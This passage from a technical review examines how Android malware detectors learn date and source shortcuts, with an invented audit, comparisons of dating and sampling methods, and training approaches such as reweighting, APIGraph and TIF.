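If r − f is still close to its original value, the detector probably does not depend on the property exchanged. If r − f is near zero, the detector has no useful signal left. If it is negative, the detector flags goodware more often than malware, as Drebin did when Liu and colleagues exchanged the years. Chow and colleagues found a similar collapse when they exchanged app stores. Many detectors will probably fall in between, with r − f lower than before but still positive.

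Performance can also fall because the test apps are unfamiliar, and two control detectors can estimate this effect. One trains on new apps of both classes and classifies the old goodware, and the other trains on old apps of both classes and classifies the new malware. Within each training set, goodware and malware come from the same period, so the controls' errors show how much of the fall would have happened without the date shortcut.

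If only one class is available from the other period, the auditor can swap just that class. False alarms on old goodware are better evidence of a date shortcut than missed new malware, because concept drift alone can cause a detector to miss new malware. A detector that passes a swap of years may still rely on the source of the samples, and testing for that requires a separate swap.

### Why a time-ordered split can miss the problem

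Many studies now train detectors on older apps and test them on newer ones. This prevents temporal leakage and fits how Kan and colleagues define temporal bias, as an inconsistency between training and test data. But the malware and goodware within each period can still differ in age.

How long a date-based shortcut keeps working depends on the gap between the build dates of the goodware and the malware. Suppose a dataset dates goodware by when developers built it, but dates malware by when VirusTotal received it, typically three years after the build. The apps listed under 2015 are then goodware built in 2015 and malware typically built in 2012, so an API call that Android added in late 2014 separates them.

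The call still works as a shortcut in tests on 2016 and 2017, because the malware listed under those years dates from 2013 and 2014. In the 2018 test, where the malware dates from 2015, the detector starts to miss malware that uses the call. A study with a two-year test period would not reveal the problem.

A shortcut based on source may keep working indefinitely, as the VirusShare results of Tegegn and Rubin suggest. Steady scores over time are therefore not good evidence that a detector has learned malicious behaviour. Exposing a shortcut requires test data in which the shortcut feature no longer predicts the label as it did in training, for example because the malicious and benign samples have the same build years or have had their build years swapped.

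### An invented audit

The following audit and all its numbers are invented. A company has a Drebin-style detector trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. It is 96% accurate on held-out apps from the same collection, and an auditor has to find out whether it relies on a shortcut.

The auditor starts with the metadata. About 97% of the goodware and 94% of the malware have appeared on Google Play, so a rule based on the store would be only 51.5% accurate. A rule based on the year alone would be 85% accurate, because the malware dates from 2015 to 2018 and the goodware from 2017 to 2020.

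For the other checks, the auditor collects 2,000 malware and 2,000 goodware apps from Google Play for each year from 2015 to 2020, dated by when developers built them. The auditor uses half of the apps to train comparison models and the rest for testing.

The first comparison model learns to predict, from the detector's features, whether goodware dates from 2015–2016 or 2019–2020. It is 96% accurate on other goodware from those years, so an app's age can clearly be predicted from the features. If the auditor counts every app that the model assigns to the older period as malware, the model also classifies 82% of the company's test apps correctly.

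The next test is attribution, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction. For 71% of the company's goodware and 6% of its malware, at least one of the ten most important features is one that Google added after 2016. In a detector trained on goodware and malware from matching years, the shares are 24% and 20%. Part of the gap between 71% and 6% is inevitable, because malware from 2015 cannot contain these features, but the result is consistent with a shortcut.

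The auditor then deletes 140 features with known dates and retrains the detector. Its accuracy on the company's data falls only from 96% to 95%. Either the detector hardly used these features or other features can replace them.

The tests within single years help to decide between these explanations. The auditor applies the original detector, with its threshold unchanged, to 1,000 new apps per class and year:

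| Year | Share of company's malware | Share of company's goodware | New malware flagged | New goodware flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30% | 0% | 99% | 58% | 70.5% |
| 2016 | 30% | 0% | 98% | 41% | 78.5% |
| 2017 | 25% | 15% | 93% | 12% | 90.5% |
| 2018 | 15% | 25% | 88% | 6% | 91.0% |
| 2019 | 0% | 30% | 61% | 2% | 79.5% |
| 2020 | 0% | 30% | 44% | 1% | 71.5% |

The average accuracy within single years is 80%. The detector flags goodware far more often when it comes from years with only malware in the training data, and flags malware far less often when it comes from years with only goodware. Each rate is based on 1,000 apps, which gives a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain this pattern. After retraining without the 140 dated features, the detector still flags 51% of the goodware from 2015, so other features must also reveal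 age.

The same table can be used to test how the detector would perform if malware and goodware swapped their distributions of years. It would flag 67% of the malware and 34% of the goodware, and its accuracy would be 67%. With the widest gap, malware from 2020 and goodware from 2015, it flags 44% of the malware and 58% of the goodware, which is worse than chance.

Finally, the auditor checks how many of these errors occur because the apps are unfamiliar to the detector. A control detector trained on both classes from 2017 to 2020 flags 11% of the goodware from 2015, compared with 58% for the company's detector. Another control, trained on both classes from 2015 to 2018, catches 58% of the malware from 2020, compared with 44% for the company's detector. Concept drift therefore explains most of the missed new malware, but unfamiliarity explains only a small part of the false alarms on old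 goodware.

The auditor concludes that the detector relies heavily on an app's age and that the company should stop quoting the 96%. The detector has also learned something else, since it flags 93% of malware and only 12% of goodware from 2017. That could be malicious behaviour or another shortcut, such as package names, but the auditor cannot tell which from these checks.

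## How should samples be dated and chosen so that the classes match?

Better sampling could have prevented the problem in the invented audit. Each month's malware and goodware should come from the same store, in a constant ratio, and researchers should use the same type of date for both classes. This is difficult because an Android app has several dates that often differ, and recent malware is scarce.

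### Three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints for a realistic test of a malware detector:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the malware and goodware must come from the same time window. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to its share in real use, which they put at 10% for Android.

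Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues had already proposed the first constraint, which prevents temporal leakage, in *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* (2015), and Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues proposed it a year later. The other two constraints were new.

The second constraint prevents temporal inconsistency between goodware and malware. Without it, Pendlebury and colleagues warn, a classifier may distinguish the two "just by their different API versions". They add that a mismatch in the training data alone does not bias the evaluation, although it can make the detector sensitive to irrelevant cues. The detector may then score badly on matched test data, but that score will still be an accurate measure of its performance.

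The evaluation of MamaDroid, the detector based on sequences of API calls, shows why the first constraint is not enough. It followed the earlier advice on time order but took goodware and malware from different periods, and the best F1, 0.99, came from data with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues retested MamaDroid with 10% malware, its F1 was 0.83 in cross-validation, 0.65 when the two classes came from different periods, and 0.32 when the data met all three constraints. They attribute the drop from 0.99 to 0.83 mostly to the lower share of malware.

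The second and third constraints also apply to cross-validation. An analyst measuring how well a detector would perform without concept drift can ignore the first constraint, but a difference in dates between the classes would still inflate the score.

The formula given for the second constraint is too weak, because it requires only that every date in a test period lie between the earliest and latest dates in that period, which is true of any set of dates. The dataset meets a stricter standard, since malware makes up 8% to 12% of the apps in every month. If both classes are weighted equally, a rule based only on the month could therefore be at most 56% accurate.

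### A split in the right order can still be mismatched

Suppose Android added an API call in 2013 and developers adopted it gradually, at the same rate in malware and goodware. It occurs in 40% of apps from 2015, 50% from 2016 and 80% from 2019. A researcher trains a detector on malware from 2012 and goodware from 2015, then tests it on malware from 2016 and goodware from 2019. The split meets the first constraint because every training app is older than every test app. It breaks the second because the malware and goodware come from different years in both the training and the test data.

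A rule that labels an app malware if it lacks the call would perform as follows:

| Data | Malware with the call | Goodware with the call | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: malware 2012, goodware 2015 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Test: malware 2016, goodware 2019 | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Matched test: both classes 2019 | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The call has nothing to do with harm, but the rule beats chance on the mismatched test. The gain is modest because the first constraint requires the test malware to be newer than the training goodware, so the test malware can contain any call that the detector saw in that goodware.

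Splitting each class by date separately can make it easier for a classifier to tell malware from goodware by date alone. In the mismatched experiment by Pendlebury and colleagues, the training malware came from 2014 and the test malware from 2015, while the training goodware came from the first half of 2016 and the test goodware from the second half. An API call that Android added in late 2015 would be missing from nearly all the malware in both sets but could be common in the goodware.

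### Four dates for one app

Researchers usually choose between four dates:

| Date | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bytecode date | when someone last modified the file containing the app's code | attackers can change it, and newer build tools remove it |
| Google Play upload date | when the app reached Google Play | does not exist for apps from other stores |
| AndroZoo crawl date | when AndroZoo downloaded the app | depends on AndroZoo's schedule |
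| VirusTotal first submission | when someone first sent the app to VirusTotal | can fall before or long after release |

Chow and colleagues recommend using the upload date to study the apps in a store. They tested whether the crawl date or the VirusTotal date could replace it, using about 430,000 apps that reached Google Play between 2021 and 2023.

The first measure, cosine similarity, compares the groups of apps that fall in a given month under each type of date. Suppose 1,000 apps reached Google Play in March and 1,000 reached VirusTotal in March, but only 200 apps are in both groups. The similarity is then 200 / √(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.2. A value of 1 would mean the two groups were identical.

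Even a constant delay lowers this measure. If every app reached VirusTotal exactly one month after its upload, the similarity would be close to zero, although the two timelines would have the same shape. Chow and colleagues therefore also used dynamic time warping, which shifts and stretches one timeline to fit the other and measures the remaining distance. They divided this distance by the distance for random dates after each app's upload, so a value of 1 means the dates are no better than random.

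| Year and class | Similarity, VirusTotal | Similarity, AndroZoo | Distance, VirusTotal | Distance, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 goodware | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 2021 malware | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 2022 goodware | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 2022 malware | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 2023 goodware | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 2023 malware | 0.21 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

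The crawl date was closer to the upload date than the VirusTotal date was in every row, but neither was a good substitute for the upload date. For malware from 2023, the VirusTotal date was no better than a random one.

These figures do not show whether the dates were wrong by weeks or by years. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a comparison of API versions, especially if both classes had the same delay. A delay that differs between the classes is more serious, because it can create an age gap in data that look matched. The crawl dates for 2022 may have this problem, since their similarity to the upload dates was 0.67 for malware but only 0.24 for goodware. Goodware had a smaller warped distance than malware, which suggests that AndroZoo collected much of that year's goodware late rather than in random order.

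### Build date or upload date?

The API calls in an app depend on when its developer built it, so a reliable build date would be the best date for removing an age shortcut. The bytecode date is the only one of the four that is meant to record when the app was built. Tegegn and Rubin used it for their matched dataset, citing earlier research that found it more reliable than the VirusTotal date when it falls within realistic bounds. They excluded apps with an implausible bytecode date, such as 1980.

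They acknowledge that these exclusions make the data less representative, but describe the implausible dates as intentional changes. Many are probably unintentional, since all Android development kits released after 2016 remove the date by default, according to Chow and colleagues. Fu, Pei and Tanha (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset*, also note that recent apps often have an invalid date such as 1980. A recent app with a plausible bytecode date may therefore come from a developer who used old or unusual build tools. If such tools are more common among malware authors, or are associated with particular kinds of goodware, excluding apps with implausible dates could introduce a new difference between the classes.

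Chow and colleagues also object that old malware keeps reappearing. They sampled malware for 2014 to 2018 by bytecode date, once from everything in AndroZoo in 2025 and once from the apps it already had when researchers built the Transcendent dataset. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. So the same sampling rule gave different malware for the same years depending on when they applied it.

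Whether to match samples by build date or upload date depends on what a study is meant to measure. Suppose malware built in 2016 is uploaded to Google Play again in 2022. Matching by build date pairs it with goodware from 2016, which removes the age difference. Matching by upload date pairs it with goodware uploaded in 2022, much of which will be newer. A detector scanning the store in 2022 would also encounter this age difference, but a study that uses upload dates should still check whether its detector relies on age.

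### STAS and the Hypercube dataset

Chow and colleagues put their recommendations into a sampling method called STAS, short for "statistically representative, TESSERACT-guided application sampling". They applied it as follows:

1. They limited the data to apps uploaded to Google Play between 2021 and 2023, and used a VirusTotal threshold of two.
2. They calculated, separately for malware and goodware, how many apps a sample needs to represent all such apps in their size, year and use of ten permissions.
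3. They increased the amount of goodware to nine times the amount of malware.

The second step adapts DADA, a method from *Debiasing Android Malware Datasets* (Miranda, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022). DADA uses a margin of error to set the sample size, as opinion polls do. For example, estimating the share of apps that request one permission to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires a sample of about 9,600 apps. DADA increases the sample size because it checks many characteristics at once, and reduces it if few apps exist to sample from.

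DADA does not treat malware and goodware separately. When Chow and colleagues used it unchanged, they got only 206 malware apps among about 27,000, and no detector scored above 0.11. With STAS, they got 196,450 apps, of which 19,645 were malware. They drew three such samples and released the first as Hypercube.

They scored detectors by the area under time (AUT), which Pendlebury and colleagues had introduced. With monthly F1 scores F_1 to F_N:

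AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (F_k + F_{k+1}) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

AUT is the average F1 over the test period, with half weight for the first and last months. Chow and colleagues average the AUT over several training periods, because the result from a single period can be misleading. On the Transcendent dataset, for example, MalScan's AUT was 0.42 when trained on 2015 and tested on 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018.

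The table gives the average AUT on the two older datasets and on two versions of the new one. Both new versions have the same amount of malware, but the first was built without the third step and so contains much less goodware.

| Detector | APIGraph (about 10% malware) | Transcendent (about 10%) | New data, 42% malware | New data, 10% malware (STAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
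| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The fall between the last two columns, which ranges from 0.14 for HCC to 0.28 for RAMDA, comes from the class ratio, not from the removal of shortcuts. Both versions cover the same store and years, and a change in class ratio alone can produce a fall of this size. For example, a detector that catches 50% of malware and flags 12% of goodware has an F1 of 0.60 if 42% of the apps are malware, but 0.39 if 10% are. Tegegn and Rubin saw a similar fall when they reduced the share of malware to 10% in the test set only.

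The STAS scores are lower than those on APIGraph and Transcendent. The class ratio cannot explain this, because those datasets also have about 10% malware. Removing the difference in source may explain part of the gap with APIGraph, where nearly all the goodware but little of the malware came from Google Play. But the new data also cover later years and include malware that only two engines flagged. When Chow and colleagues lowered APIGraph's threshold from 15 engines to 2, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77. They did not build a version of Hypercube that differs only in having mismatched dates or stores, so the effect of the removed shortcuts is unknown.

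Tegegn and Rubin trained five detectors on matched data from Google Play, using apps from 2020 and 2021, and tested them on apps from 2022 and 2023. With equal classes, the average F1 was 0.92. Drebin, one of the five, scored only 0.59 on the new data with 42% malware. Store and class ratio were almost the same in the two datasets, and the years overlapped, so other choices must matter a great deal. Tegegn and Rubin required five detections instead of two, kept one version of each app and used bytecode dates.

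### Other dated collections

Other recent datasets also provide dates, but their classes may still not match. Fu and colleagues built a dataset of 36,000 goodware and 4,000 malware apps from 2021 to 2024 to avoid temporal bias. All the goodware comes from Google Play and has an upload date. However, 3,212 of the malware apps had no upload date, so the researchers used the VirusTotal date, and some of the malware came from another repository, MalwareBazaar. Apps listed under the same year can therefore differ in age and source.

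Fu and colleagues checked the dates against Android's history. For each app, they found the most recently introduced Android API call it used, which gives the app's earliest possible release date. At most 0.02% of apps had a recorded year earlier than that, so they concluded that the dates were reliable. However, the check detects only dates that are too early, so malware from 2014 that first reached VirusTotal in 2022 would pass.

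The split also leaves a mismatch in the training data. The test set uses all 400 malware apps from 2024, so the training malware dates from 2021 to 2023, while 5,400 of the 32,400 training goodware apps date from 2024. The training data break down as follows:

| Year | Share of training malware | Share of training goodware |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 66% | 28% |
| 2022 | 28% | 28% |
| 2023 | 6% | 28% |
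| 2024 | 0% | 17% |

If both classes are weighted equally, a rule based only on the year would be 69% accurate on these data. The test apps all carry the same year, so the mismatch in years alone should not inflate the detector's reported F1 of 0.89. The differences in source and type of date could inflate it, because they also affect the test data.

LAMDA, Haque and colleagues' dataset, covers 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. The team aimed for 50,000 apps per class and year while preserving the distribution over months, but could not find enough malware in some years. Chow and colleagues object that LAMDA relies on crawl dates and does not resolve the biases they identified.

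The shortage of malware also makes LAMDA's recent scores hard to interpret. Its 2025 data contain 23 malware and 44,640 goodware apps. From 2018 to 2025, the best tree-based detector wrongly flagged an average of 1.3% of goodware. At that rate, a detector would raise about 580 false alarms on the 2025 data, and its F1 would be only 0.07 even if it caught all 23 malware apps. The low average F1 that Haque and colleagues report for 2018 to 2025 is therefore partly due to the class ratio, but the rise in missed malware is not.

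*MH-1M* (2025) is even larger, with 1.34 million apps from more than a decade, and its metadata include compilation dates. Researchers could use these dates to match the older apps, but they would need to check how many of the newer apps' dates are valid.

### What strict matching costs

Strict matching leaves little recent malware. LAMDA has 41,648 malware apps for 2022 but only 7,892 for 2023 and 794 for 2024. Other requirements reduce the number further. Fu and colleagues required 15 detections, and only 17 malware apps from 2024 in their dataset had an upload date.

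A lower VirusTotal threshold, meaning that fewer engines must flag an app for it to count as malware, yields more malware samples. Chow and colleagues report that a threshold of four excludes over 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one engine has flagged. But a lower threshold also lets in more goodware that a few engines flagged by mistake.

Some of the shortage of recent malware may come from labels that are not yet final. Tegegn and Rubin note that antivirus engines can change their verdicts even two years after an app appears. AndroZoo's stored verdicts usually date from when it first received the app. Haque and colleagues used these verdicts for LAMDA, so some of its goodware from 2024 and 2025 may be malware that the engines did not yet recognise. Waiting a year or more gives better labels, but the dataset then cannot be used to test a detector on the newest malware.

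Limiting the data to Google Play excludes most of AndroZoo's malware, which has never appeared there. A good score on Google Play is also weak evidence of performance on other stores, as the experiments with different markets showed. Chow and colleagues advise researchers who want to cover several stores to sample malware and goodware from each one separately and report a score for each. Outside Google Play, researchers would have to do this without upload dates.

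The limit also makes the third constraint harder to meet. The 10% estimate is for Android apps in general, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that it dates from 2019 and may no longer hold. The share of malware on Google Play appears to be much lower. Tegegn and Rubin put it below 1%, and the unchanged DADA sample also contained less than 1%. If 0.78% of apps were malware, the detector that catches half of the malware and flags 12% of the goodware would have an F1 of 0.06.

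## Can training remove the dependence on date and source?

Strict matching leaves little recent malware, so it would be useful to train on mismatched data and correct for the mismatch during training. This can work if the data contain some malware and some goodware from each period. If all the malware is old and all the goodware is new, no training method can separate age from malicious behaviour using the data alone.

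### When all the malware is old

Suppose a string occurs in 60% of a dataset's malware, all from 2011, and in 10% of its goodware, all from 2019. The string may be a sign of malice that is equally common in both years. Or it may have nothing to do with malice and have gone out of use in both classes. The two explanations predict the following shares:

| | Malware 2011 | Goodware 2019 | Malware 2019 | Goodware 2011 |
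|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | yes | yes | no | no |
| Share with the string, if it indicates malice | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Share with the string, if it indicates age | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

The explanations differ only for the two groups that the dataset lacks. The training data is the same under both explanations, so a training method produces the same detector. If that detector treats the string as a sign of malware, it will wrongly flag old goodware if the second explanation is true, and if it ignores the string, it will discard real evidence if the first is true. Collecting more apps from the two groups already in the dataset would only measure the 60% and the 10% more precisely, and a more complex model would not resolve the ambiguity either.

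Information from outside the dataset can help. Android's documentation shows which calls did not exist in 2011, and an analyst can examine what the code around a string does. Goodware from 2011 would also help, and it is much easier to find than recent malware. If the string occurs in 60% of that goodware too, age explains the whole difference. Predicting how common the string is in malware from 2019 still requires an assumption, for example that the string fell out of use equally fast in malware and goodware. That may be wrong, since malware authors often reuse old code.

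### Reweighting when the periods overlap

Now suppose that a dataset has 1,000 malware and 1,000 goodware apps, and that 10% of each class comes from the period in which the other class is common. A researcher can give each app a weight that makes label and period independent:

w = P(label) × P(period) / P(label, period)

Half the apps are malware and half are old, but 45% are both, so each old malware app has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. New malware makes up 5% of the apps, so each new malware app has a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5.

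| Group | Apps | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old malware | 900 | 0.56 | 500 |
| New malware | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Old goodware | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| New goodware | 900 | 0.56 | 500 |

Training multiplies the penalty for misclassifying an app by the app's weight. In the earlier example, a call occurs in 70% of new apps and no old ones, and a rule labels an app malware if it lacks the call. Without weights, the rule is correct for 900 old malware, 30 new malware and 630 new goodware apps, so its accuracy is 78%. With weights, its accuracy is 50%, so the detector gains nothing by learning the rule.

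The price is a smaller effective sample, because a few apps now carry half the total weight. A standard estimate is:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 2,000² / (1,800 × 0.56² + 200 × 5²) ≈ 720

The 2,000 apps therefore carry about as much information as 720 equally weighted ones, which is still more than the 400 that would remain if only 100 apps were kept from each group. In general, if a share e of each class comes from its rarer period, n_eff is 4e(1 − e) times the number of apps. If that share were 1% instead of 10%, the 2,000 apps would be equivalent to only about 79. At 0%, two of the groups are empty, and weighting cannot make up for the missing apps.

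Each new malware app counts as much as nine old ones, so a wrong label or a single large malware family among those 100 apps can distort the result. Weighting also corrects only the properties used to define the groups. Balancing two stores as well as two periods requires eight groups, and some of them may be empty. Weights may have little effect on a neural network, because once it classifies every training app correctly, few errors are left to reweight.

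### Grouping calls with similar meanings

Another approach is to change the features so that they depend less on the Android version. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing State-of-the-art Classifiers with API Semantics to Detect Evolved Android Malware*, introduced a method called APIGraph, which shares its name with their dataset. It replaces individual API calls with groups of similar calls, in four steps:

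1. It extracts the methods, classes, packages and permissions from Android's documentation. For API level 29, there are 67,209 of these.
2. It records ten types of relation between them, such as "requires this permission" or "use this call instead".
3. It represents each item and each type of relation as a vector, chosen so that an item's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the vector of the related item. Calls with similar relations therefore end up close together.
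4. It sorts the calls into 2,000 groups by the distance between their vectors.

APIGraph groups related calls, and a detector then records whether an app uses any call in a group. For example, successive versions of the XLoader malware sent stolen data through a web request, a plain network socket and an encrypted socket. The three calls require the same permission and can produce the same type of error, so APIGraph can group them. A detector trained on the first version then has a better chance of recognising the others.

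The same mechanism could weaken a date shortcut. If getDeviceId() and its replacement getImei() are in one group, a 2011 app that calls the first and a 2019 app that calls the second have the same feature. But the group can still indicate age if fewer recent apps read the phone's identifier. APIGraph also changes only the API calls among Drebin's features, so the Mobile Ads activity and the READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE permission would not change. Both had some of the largest contributions when Liu and colleagues mismatched the years.

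Zhang and colleagues tested APIGraph on 322,594 apps from 2012 to 2018, with malware making up 10% of each month's apps. They trained four detectors on one year and tested them on the next. In a separate experiment, they retrained each detector whenever its F1 fell below 0.8 and counted how many apps an analyst would have to label for this between 2013 and 2018.

| Detector | Average AUT without APIGraph | Average AUT with APIGraph | Apps to label without | Apps to label with |
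|---|---|---|---|---|
| MamaDroid | 0.627 | 0.748 | 22,411 | 14,999 |
| DroidEvolver | 0.734 | 0.877 | 20,767 | 12,913 |
| Drebin | 0.750 | 0.867 | 167,005 | 6,173 |
| Drebin-DL (neural network) | 0.799 | 0.868 | 28,408 | 9,292 |

An extended study, *Slowing Down the Aging of Learning-based Malware Detectors with API Knowledge* (2022), reports that APIGraph slowed the ageing of five detectors on Android and Windows by 5.9% to 19.6%.

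A difference in recorded dates cannot explain these gains, because the months match. However, the sources differ, as Chow and colleagues point out, so a detector could have used a source artifact both with and without APIGraph.

The gains may also depend on the dataset. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, tested APIGraph on other data with DeepDrebin, which has the same design as Drebin-DL. Both teams trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015. APIGraph raised the AUT from 0.829 to 0.878 in the original study, but only from 0.859 to 0.868 in the 2025 study. In later test years, it made almost no difference.

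Zhang and colleagues also found that successive samples of a malware family share nearly all their groups, but far fewer of their individual calls. Part of this difference would appear even with random groups, because a group contains about 30 calls on average and counts as present if an app uses any of them. Random groups of the same size would be a useful control.

The 2,000 groups could also easily reveal an app's age, since 154 features were enough to do so in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

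### Looking for features that work in every period

TIF, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, changes the training process instead of the features. It divides the training apps by month and favours patterns that predict malware equally well in every month. In invariant learning, the theory behind the method, each month is called an environment. If φ(x) is the network's internal representation of app x, and y is 1 for malware and 0 for goodware, the aim is:

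E[y | φ(x), month A] = E[y | φ(x), month B], for all months A and B

In other words, apps with the same representation should have the same probability of being malware, whichever month they come from.

TIF trains a network in two stages. In the first, the network learns to separate malware from goodware within each month. It also learns several reference points for each class and places each app near the ones that app most resembles. This form of contrastive learning allows malware to fall into several clusters instead of one, since malware families differ widely.

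The second stage adds a penalty for patterns whose reliability varies from month to month. TIF multiplies the network's output by a scale factor, set to 1, and calculates how quickly each month's error would change if the factor changed. The penalty is the average of the squared rates. Suppose 90% of the apps with a certain string are malware in January but only 50% in June, and the network gives them all a 70% probability. Its output before conversion to a probability is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The rate of change is (0.7 − 0.9) × 0.85 = −0.17 in January and (0.7 − 0.5) × 0.85 = 0.17 in June, so making the network more confident would reduce January's error but increase June's. The penalty is 0.17², or about 0.03, and the network can reduce it to zero by ignoring the string.

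This requires both classes in every period. If all the old apps are malware and all the new ones are goodware, any representation shared by an old and a new app has a 100% probability of being malware in one period and 0% in the other. The condition can then hold only if old and new apps never share a representation, which means the network would separate them perfectly by age. Zheng and colleagues state more generally that the environments must expose the unstable information that training is supposed to remove.

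Zheng and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to June 2025, 357,344 apps in all. The table shows the AUT for some of the test years. It includes T-stability, an earlier and simpler method that limits a linear detector's use of features whose behaviour changes over time.

| Test year | DeepDrebin | DeepDrebin with TIF's contrastive learning only | DeepDrebin with full TIF | Drebin with T-stability |
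|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.824 |
| 2018 | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.794 | 0.718 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.716 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.662 |

TIF improved DeepDrebin in every year, but the penalty for unstable patterns accounts for only part of the gain. In 2015, contrastive learning alone provided 0.054 of the 0.069 improvement. The penalty contributed more in 2018 and almost nothing in 2021. T-stability did worse in the early years but nearly matched TIF by 2021.

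TIF can leave a classifier dependent on source artifacts. If the malware in every month comes largely from one repository, a string that reveals the repository predicts malware equally well in every month, so TIF's penalty does not discourage the classifier from using it. The dataset extends Transcendent, in which goodware had appeared on Google Play far more often than malware. For later samples of the Airpush adware family, the most important feature for TIF was an address on play.google.com. The Mobile Ads activity ranked seventh, but was not in the top ten for DeepDrebin without TIF. Zheng and colleagues emphasise other highly ranked features, such as the intent that Android sends when a user unlocks the phone, which adware can use to decide when to show advertisements. Rankings for two adware families are too little evidence to tell whether TIF relies less on age or source overall.

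### Slower decay or less reliance on age?

A higher AUT shows that a detector remains useful for longer, but not why. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) investigated why a linear SVM's performance declined on the Transcendent dataset, using only the five largest malware families. For each test month, they trained one comparison model with that month's malware and goodware added to the training data, and another with only the malware added. The two performed almost equally well, so changes in goodware had little effect. Most of the decline came from two malware families, Airpush and Dnotua.

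A method can therefore raise the AUT on such data by recognising new variants of a few families, even if it relies on age as much as before. A test on newer apps also contains no old goodware, so it can't reveal the false alarms a date shortcut would cause there. Windows evaluations have the same limitation. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) reports that its method, MME, outperformed APIGraph on nearly every measure, but the comparison measures how well detectors cope with evolving malware rather than how much they rely on age.

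Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues trained on malware and goodware from different periods, so their results do not show whether their methods can correct such a mismatch. A direct test would be to train one detector with the method and one without it, on data like the 900 and 100 apps above, and then run a swap test on both. If the method reduces reliance on age, the detector trained with it should flag much less old goodware than the other, while still catching about as much malware from matched years. The comparison should include simple reweighting, since a complicated method is worthwhile only if it does better.

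### Training against a source classifier

A domain discriminator is a classifier that predicts which collection a sample came from. One use is to correct sampling bias. Suppose a company has a labelled training set and an equally large, unlabelled sample of the apps its customers install. It trains a discriminator to tell the two apart, then weights each training app by the predicted odds that the app came from the customers' sample. A predicted probability of 80% gives a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a probability of 20% gives a weight of 0.25. The weighted training set then resembles the apps that customers install.

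Weighting the training apps corrects their mixture but does not break the link between label and period, because the weights do not depend on the labels. If the training malware is old, the goodware is new, and customers install mostly new apps, the goodware gets high weights and the malware low ones, but age still separates the two classes.

A detector can also be trained against a discriminator, a model that predicts an app's source from the detector's internal representation. The detector is trained to produce a representation that predicts malware well but makes the discriminator fail. *Skin Deep Unlearning* tested this kind of unlearning on a similar problem in skin cancer classifiers, which can rely on surgical markings or rulers in the images.

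The experiments in *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) used training sets deliberately skewed by duplicating images that contained markings or rulers. Each unlearning method reduced the resulting bias.

*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) grouped training images by the artifacts they contained and trained models to perform well across the groups. On images from new collections, success depended on how closely the artifacts resembled those in the training data. Similarly, a malware detector trained to ignore the difference between Google Play and Anzhi might still respond to traces of another store. Those traces may also be harder to isolate than a ruler in a photograph, since they can be spread over many libraries, addresses and component names.

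Training a detector against a discriminator that predicts the period can do harm if label and period are correlated. In the example with 900 and 100 apps, most malware is old and most goodware is new, so the discriminator could use a perfect detector's verdicts to guess the period correctly for 1,800 of the 2,000 apps. Training would then penalise the detector for correct verdicts. Researchers can avoid this by running the discriminator separately within malware and within goodware, where a perfect detector gives every app the same verdict, which can't be used to predict the period. With complete confounding, each class has apps from only one period, so the discriminator has nothing to learn.

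Even within one class, hiding the period can remove real evidence of malicious behaviour. Premium-rate text messages were more common in early malware, so a representation that preserves this behaviour also contains some information about a sample's age. Such information may remain even when the discriminator fails to detect it. An auditor can check by training a new classifier to predict the period or source from the finished representation.

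### Judging behaviour instead of learning from labels

PRAXIS, the detector by Song and colleagues, avoids mismatched training data by not training on labelled apps. A language model reads an app's permissions, components, intents, sensitive API calls and native function names, and proposes attacks that these might support. PRAXIS discards a proposal if it cannot find a connected chain in the code with an entry point, a data source and an effect. The language model then judges the remaining behaviours together and in context.

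In one example, an app posing as a banking app asked for access to text messages. PRAXIS found code that ran whenever a message arrived, read its contents and sent them to a remote server. This reasoning does not depend on how old the calls involved are.

Song and colleagues compared PRAXIS with detectors including Drebin, which they trained on 30,000 apps from 2021 to 2023. Their reported rates correspond to these numbers of errors:

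| Test apps | Error | PRAXIS | Drebin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 malware, 2024–2026 | missed | 35 | 82 |
| 300 goodware, 2024–2026 | wrongly flagged | 10 | 10 |
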